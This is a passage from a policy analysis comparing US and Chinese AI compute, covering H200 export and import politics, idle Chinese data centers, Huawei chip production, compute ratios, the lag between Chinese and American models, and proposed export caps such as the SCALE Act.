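The H200 has the same rated speed as the H100, with more and faster memory. The United States barred its sale to China until President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let approved customers buy it. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the conditions include independent testing, a 25 percent tariff and a cap on exports at half the number shipped to American customers.

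China then became the main obstacle. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report, cites two people who said about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong. Beijing had let some in, including about 10,000 for each of several large internet companies, but had not approved imports on a large scale. Earlier reporting suggested it might approve fewer than 200,000, for training, because it wanted companies to use Chinese chips for inference. By the end of October, mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier.

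According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, most of the licensed chips must stay in Hong Kong, which can't power them. The 600,000 chips would need about 750 megawatts, only 7 percent of the nominal power of the mainland's empty racks (own calculation).

Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, also said on 17 November 2026 that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips, which include the H200, to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Kress gave no reason. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the previous quarter. At an assumed $25,000 to $30,000 each, that is 80,000 to 96,000 chips (own calculation). If the stockpile is 600,000 chips, most of it must have come from earlier sales or through buyers outside China.

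If Beijing let in all 600,000 H200s, they would add about 590 EFLOPS, or 23 percent of the September 2026 total. Bringing local centers up to a normal rate of use would recover only 150 to 390 EFLOPS, based on the 6 to 15 percent loss estimated earlier (own calculations). The H200s would also be much better for training. Import policy therefore matters more to China's near-term capacity than the local centers do.

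The new American limits on renting chips abroad could bring some idle chips in China into use. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China," according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Companies that lose access to foreign data centers could move some inference to domestic chips, but weak local centers couldn't replace the Blackwell clusters those companies use for training.

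### Domestic chips

Chinese manufacturers could also supply chips for the empty buildings, but they can't yet meet demand. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, assumes in its middle scenario that Huawei will make one million AI chips in 2026, half Ascend 910Cs and half Ascend 950s, and two million Ascend 950s in 2027. That comes to about 625,000 H100e in 2026 and 980,000 in 2027 (own calculations). The high scenario doubles the number of chips.

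These assumptions date from soon after the H200 decision of December 2025, and the middle scenario may already be too low, because the official total rose by about a million H100e in the first nine months of 2026. Huawei may have made more than McGuire assumed, or other manufacturers, smugglers and late registrations may account for the rest.

McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could produce 1.5 million AI chip dies, the pieces of silicon inside the chips, in 2025 but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it was short of high-bandwidth memory. Space is much less of a problem, since at the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger site, chips equivalent to 625,000 H100s would need 1.3 gigawatts, about 13 percent of the nominal power of China's empty racks (own calculation).

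### Keeping the reserve separate

An estimate of China's AI capacity should record the capacity that is effective now and list idle capacity separately, with the conditions under which it could be brought into use. The first row of the table is the previous estimate for general work, based on the September 2026 total.

| Entry | Size | Suitable work | What would release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present effective capacity | 2,200–2,440 EFLOPS | General mix, mainly inference | Already available |
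| Idle chips in local centers | 150–390 EFLOPS | Inference and fine-tuning | Lower rents, working software, better locations |
| H200s in Hong Kong | About 590 EFLOPS | Training and inference | Beijing's approval |
| Empty buildings ready for AI servers | 0 EFLOPS; an unknown part of 10 GW | Depends on the chips | More imports or domestic output |
| Buildings unfit for AI servers | 0 EFLOPS; the rest of the 10 GW | None before conversion | New power distribution and cooling, then chips |

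The H200s and the buildings should count as one addition, because the chips would go into the buildings. An estimate for frontier training should leave out the idle local chips, even as a reserve.

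## What this means for comparing the United States and China

Subtracting local waste barely changes how far China trails the United States in computing power. It lowers China's share of the world's AI compute from roughly 5 percent to between 4.3 and 4.7 percent (own calculation), while the share can range from 5 to 15 percent depending on which chips are counted. The American total also includes chips that are idle or do other work, so subtracting waste only from China's total makes the gap look wider than it is. Chip production and the amount of compute one developer can gather matter much more than local waste. The United States has large advantages in both, but its models are only months ahead of China's.

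### The subtraction and the margin of error

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. That share of the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide is about 14.2 million. The narrowest count for China, which covers only legal imports and Huawei's chips, is 1.16 million, so the five companies had about 12 times as much compute. Reducing the Chinese figure by 6 percent raises the ratio to 13 to 1, and reducing it by 15 percent raises the ratio to 14 to 1 (own calculations).

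Adding smuggled chips and the smaller Chinese makers moves the ratio much further, to 7 to 1. Epoch's range for smuggling alone spans 1.3 million H100e, while 6 to 15 percent of the chips in China is only 120,000 to 300,000 H100e. Offshore chips also complicate the comparison, because a chip that Oracle owns in Malaysia and rents to ByteDance is American by ownership and Chinese by use.

Careless use of units can distort the comparison more than any of this. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, forecast 14.3 million AI accelerators for the United States and 4.6 million for China at the end of 2025. The ratio is only about 3 to 1 because the forecast counts weak and strong chips equally, as the paper acknowledges. The paper also finds that five American labs had about 30 times the 300 EFLOPS China was aiming for nationally, but it rates each H100 at 4 PFLOPS,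 which is Nvidia's sparse 8-bit figure. With the dense FP16 rating, the ratio falls to about 7 (own calculation). China's target was probably in FP32, so even this ratio may not compare like with like.

### Idle and diverted chips in the United States

The American total should also be reduced, because many of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million were in operation if chips take three months to go from sale to use, and 12 million if they take six. That reduces the total by 20 to 40 percent, more than local waste reduces China's. The cloud company CoreWeave had cut its installation time from about three months to weeks by late 2025, but Nvidia may record a sale before a cloud company receives the chips. The delay is longer where a new data center has to wait for power.

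Chinese buyers have to install their chips too. But MIIT surveys working facilities, so comparing its total with worldwide sales favors the United States.

Unsold cloud capacity is probably a small loss now. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of GPUs rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, and that Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1. Rented chips can still be idle, though. Average utilization among Cast AI's customers was 5 percent.

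A larger part of the American stock does useful work that has little to do with frontier AI. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e, and outside estimates for mid-2025 suggest that roughly half of its compute went to recommender systems for posts and advertisements. Those systems may have used about 1.15 million H100e, as much as all the legal imports and Huawei chips in the narrow count for China (own calculation). ByteDance also uses some of its chips for recommender systems in its video apps.

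The estimates for the five leading American developers in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) add up to 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. The table shows how the comparison changes with the discount (own calculations). The first American figure, 14.2 million, covers the five owners and leaves out companies such as xAI and CoreWeave. The Chinese figure includes smuggled chips but not offshore ones.

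| Comparison | US (million H100e) | China (million H100e) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 14.2 | 2.03 | 7.0 |
| China less 15% for local waste | 14.2 | 1.73 | 8.2 |
| US less 20% for chips not yet running | 11.4 | 2.03 | 5.6 |
| Both discounts | 11.4 | 1.73 | 6.6 |
| China less 80%, as in the popular claim | 14.2 | 0.41 | 35 |
| Only the five American developers' chips against all of China's | 6.1 | 2.03 | 3.0 |

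With both discounts, the ratio ends up close to where it started. The last two rows show how far discounting only one country can shift it. Applying the 80 percent claim to China alone makes it look much further behind, while leaving out America's cloud and advertising chips but counting every H20 in Gansu makes the two countries look closer.

### Production and concentration

Epoch AI's median estimates for 2026 are that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips, with the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and that Nvidia will ship 5.9 million, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would be under 4 percent of Nvidia's in computing power, and at most 6 percent within Epoch's ranges. At that rate, Nvidia would ship as much computing power in three to six days as local waste removes from China's September 2026 total (own calculation).

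Comparing Huawei with Nvidia leaves out other chipmakers in both countries. If Huawei again supplies about three-quarters of China's domestic chips, all Chinese makers together would reach 5 percent of Nvidia's output (own calculation). Including the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves in the US total would lower that percentage.

Huawei's position could get worse before it improves. Only about 240,000 of this year's chips use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and the rest depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output would stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. This scenario is deliberately strict, since Huawei could keep using slower memory. But even an implausible tenfold boost from smuggling in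 2028 would raise Huawei's output to only 11 percent of Nvidia's.

Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. Its next system links up to 8,192 of them, while Nvidia's current racks link 72. Chips at opposite ends of the Huawei system have to share connections, so its speed depends heavily on software that keeps related work close together. That software is still immature. DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei chips, even after Huawei sent engineers to help.

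The second American advantage is concentration. These are the estimates in Epoch AI's explorer for the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100e used | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

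OpenAI alone used about as much computing capacity as MIIT counted in all of China, 1.61 million H100e. China's five or so near-frontier developers share the country's chips with everyone else. If they had half of ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million H100e, which includes offshore chips, and split it equally, each would have 280,000, about a sixth of OpenAI's total. If they also received all the capacity that local waste removes from the official total, each would gain only 20,000 to 50,000 (own calculations).

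### Power, totals and the best chips

*Abundant electricity isn't enough*, published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's (ASPI) The Strategist, uses the idle centers to rebut the argument by Elon Musk and others that China's abundant electricity could win it the AI race. Cheap power drew data centers to western provinces that lacked customers, skilled workers and fast enough connections. Some of those centers run at 20 to 30 percent of capacity, though the government wanted more than 60 percent. Guizhou, often presented as the model province, has not made a profit on its data centers.

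ASPI is right that electricity doesn't become computing power without chips and customers. Its evidence for a national failure is weaker, because it relies on the same range for "some" centers that other writers have overgeneralized. ASPI also treats electricity subsidies of up to 50 percent for centers with domestic chips as a sign of weak demand, but they may instead offset the chips' inefficiency.

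Cheap power helps with that inefficiency. Western solar can cost as little as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with up to 0.43 in parts of the east. Horinger needs about 2.5 times as much power per H100e as Colossus 2, so the cheapest western electricity roughly offsets the cost of the extra power (own calculation). JPMorganChase still counts energy as a growing Chinese advantage and hardware as America's clearest one. China currently has spare power but is short of chips.

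Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, took the opposite view from ASPI on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in April 2026. He argued that China already has enough compute to build frontier AI, because AI work can be spread across many chips in parallel and energy there is practically free. "Why can't they just put 4x, 10x, as many chips together?" Huang asked. Nvidia wanted to sell chips to China, so he had a reason to play down what export controls achieve.

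China can make up for weaker chips by using more of them in a single project, as the large models trained on domestic chips show. It can't do this for the country as a whole, because it makes fewer AI chips than Nvidia rather than 4 or 10 times as many. At this year's average performance, Huawei would need to make about 39 million chips to match Nvidia's output, 26 times as many as Epoch expects it to make. Matching OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 would take about 3 million chips, or two years of production (own calculations).

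Huang also said that China makes 60 percent of the world's mainstream chips. ChinaTalk responds that such a figure would mostly cover chips for cars, washing machines and motors, which are useless for AI. It mainly argues that training the best model depends on having the best chips concentrated in a few places. To make up for weak chips, Chinese companies would have to pool them more than any American lab does, even though they compete fiercely. CSIS similarly asks whether at least one Chinese lab can gather enough compute, though it was more confident that China could keep up for a while.

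Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, gives more weight to total compute. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Heim compares compute to factory equipment. A country with few production lines can still build one excellent product, but it can't make many or try as many new designs. Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones in 2025, which didn't happen, but thought the United States would keep its advantage because it could use far more "AI workers" across the economy. The commentary puts that advantage at roughly 10 to 1, although its own chart, with 77 percent for the United States and 12 percent for China, implies 6.4 to 1.

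Heim and ChinaTalk address different questions, and local waste matters more for Heim's. An idle chip in a small city could run an AI worker if the model fits on it, so losing 6 to 15 percent of China's chips reduces output.

However, H100e understates China's position for the same question because it ignores memory bandwidth. The 1.5 million H20s in China count as 224,000 H100e but have as much memory bandwidth as 1.8 million H100s (own calculation). For work limited by memory bandwidth, measuring capacity by bandwidth instead would add far more to China's total than local waste subtracts.

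### The gap between the models

The best Chinese model was about three months behind the best public American one in early December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a proprietary model first reached the current score of each leading open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag depends on the date of measurement because it grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out. It was 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights on 4 November.

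Other tests mostly show a longer lag. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, the lag has averaged seven months since 2023. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. Epoch AI also compared open-weight with closed models in 2026, and its *Open-weight models* lists a separate result for cyber capabilities.

| Period | What was compared | Lag | Measured by |
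|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Early 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months | CAISI |
| October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber capabilities | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best public model | 93 days | Raschka |

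How far Chinese models lag American ones depends on the task. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 well below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks in July. That month, Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's general ranking. By mid-September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). These comparisons use released models, and American labs may have had stronger unreleased ones.

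Percentage gaps make the two countries look closer. Caixin Global (2026) reports a gap of 2.7 percent between the top models in Stanford's 2026 AI Index. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that in October Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3 percent on the LiveBench test, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. Only three of the top 15 models on that test were Chinese.

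A percentage gap between two models' test scores has no fixed meaning because it varies with the test. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score is 8 percent below Claude Fable 5.2's on the index that Raschka used. On Artificial Analysis's other index, the scores are 47 and 65, a gap of 28 percent (own calculations). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports the second pair of scores and notes that a recent change in method had hurt Chinese models somewhat. A lag in months is easier to interpret, though it too depends on the test.

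### How a small share keeps up

A single training run uses very little of a country's compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with 4.2 trillion trillion calculations. All the chips in the official Chinese total for the end of 2025 could do that in about two hours if they could work as one cluster at an MFU of 40 percent (own calculation). Labs use most of their research compute for experiments rather than final runs, so developing the model took much more compute than this. Even so, China's total would have to be many times smaller to rule out a model of this kind.

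Later developers also get more from each calculation. Kimi K2 Thinking took a fifth of the computing that GPT-4 took in 2023, but scored 145 on Epoch's index, compared with 126 for GPT-4. xAI's Grok 4 came out four months before Kimi and scored 147, with perhaps 120 times as much computing as Kimi, though Epoch calls its estimate for Grok speculative. Releasing a slightly weaker model a few months later seems to take far less computing than releasing first.

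Part of the saving may come from distillation, in which a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them. The Korea Times reports that on 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese developers of distilling American models in aggressive and targeted campaigns. Several leading Chinese labs deny relying on distillation. Nobody outside the companies can say how many months it saves, but a developer that learns from a stronger model's answers needs fewer experiments of its own. Distillation would also help explain why Chinese models have stayed close to American ones without overtaking them.

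Offshore compute and the concentration of compute in a few companies explain much of the rest, because the few companies that train China's best models never relied on the idle local centers.

Some of these supports are weakening. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Zhipu has delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, while data centers elsewhere in Asia now have capacity to spare. Anthropic has strengthened its defenses against distillation. The article suggests that the lag could grow to nine months. It gives no method for that number, and a single strong Chinese release could prove it wrong, but a growing lag is plausible. If the lag does grow, lost access to foreign chips and models will be a more likely cause than empty racks in western China.

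### Policies built on totals

In August 2025, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, proposed limiting both China's total computing power and the quality of the chips it can buy. His proposal, set out in a letter to the Commerce Department (House Select Committee on China, 2025), would allow sales of chips only marginally better than the best China can make in commercial quantities. The accompanying announcement, *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI* (House Select Committee on China, 2025), says the aim is to limit China's total computing power to 10 percent of America's.

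Whether China was already over that limit depends on how its chips are counted. The limit is 1.42 million H100e, which is 10 percent of the five American owners' 14.2 million. The table compares it with the Chinese figures for the end of 2025 (own calculations; the waste deduction does not apply to offshore chips).

| Chinese chips counted | Million H100e | After 6–15% for waste | Over the cap? |
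|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei | 1.16 | 0.99–1.09 | No |
| Plus smaller Chinese makers | 1.37 | 1.16–1.29 | No |
| Official total | 1.61 | 1.37–1.51 | Yes, but perhaps not after the deduction |
| All chips in China, including smuggled ones | 2.03 | 1.73–1.91 | Yes |
| Plus offshore compute | 3.05 | 2.75–2.93 | Yes |

The waste deduction could change the answer in only one row. Counting only the American chips in operation would lower the cap to 1.14 million, slightly below even the narrowest Chinese count.

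A cap on effective capacity would also give China a strange incentive, because every idle center would entitle it to more American chips. A cap on installed chips avoids that, but it counts a million H100e scattered over hundreds of cities the same as a million held by one developer. It would also rise with the American total. If that total tripled in 2026, as the world's did in 2025, the cap would reach about 4.3 million H100e (own calculation), well above the 2.6 million China had officially installed by September.

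Moolenaar's later bill, the SCALE Act, would limit exports mainly by chip quality. According to the House Select Committee on China, it would permit exports only up to 110 percent of the performance of the best chips China can make at scale, and the Commerce Department would publish measures of processing power, memory and connections between chips. If Commerce took Huawei's 910C as the benchmark and looked only at FP16 speed, the limit would be 0.84 H100e (own calculation). That would allow exports of the H20, which is well under the limit, but not the H200.

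ChinaTalk prefers this per-chip limit because it targets the chips that matter most for frontier models. But the limit doesn't restrict how many chips China buys, and enough permitted chips could still add a lot of inference capacity. The bill's text in U.S. Congress' *119 HR 8306* still calls for figures on aggregate AI hardware, and its export policy would cover remote access, which a count of chips inside China misses. The bill has not advanced far. PolicySoup's *SCALE Act* shows that it went to two House committees after Moolenaar introduced it on 15 April 2026, and AIP's *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act of 2026* lists no co-sponsors.

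Moonshot's three-month lag is a good reason for American policymakers not to conclude from the idle centers that Chinese developers can't keep up. China's leading developers are also desperate for better chips, so officials would be wrong to infer from the same centers that China has chips to spare and that selling it more would make little difference.

China's headline growth does not show that it is catching up. The official total grew by 146 percent in the year to September 2026, though part of that increase probably came from wider coverage. The world's stock of AI compute grew by about 200 percent in 2025. If it kept growing at that pace, China's share would have fallen by nearly a fifth over the year to September 2026 (own calculation).

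This second mistake has consequences beyond export controls. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China allows. Qian replies in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans rarely agree on how large that lead is or needs to be, partly because they mistake China's plans for achievements and its resources for capabilities. Qian gives China's electricity as one example, and the target of 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030 could easily become another.
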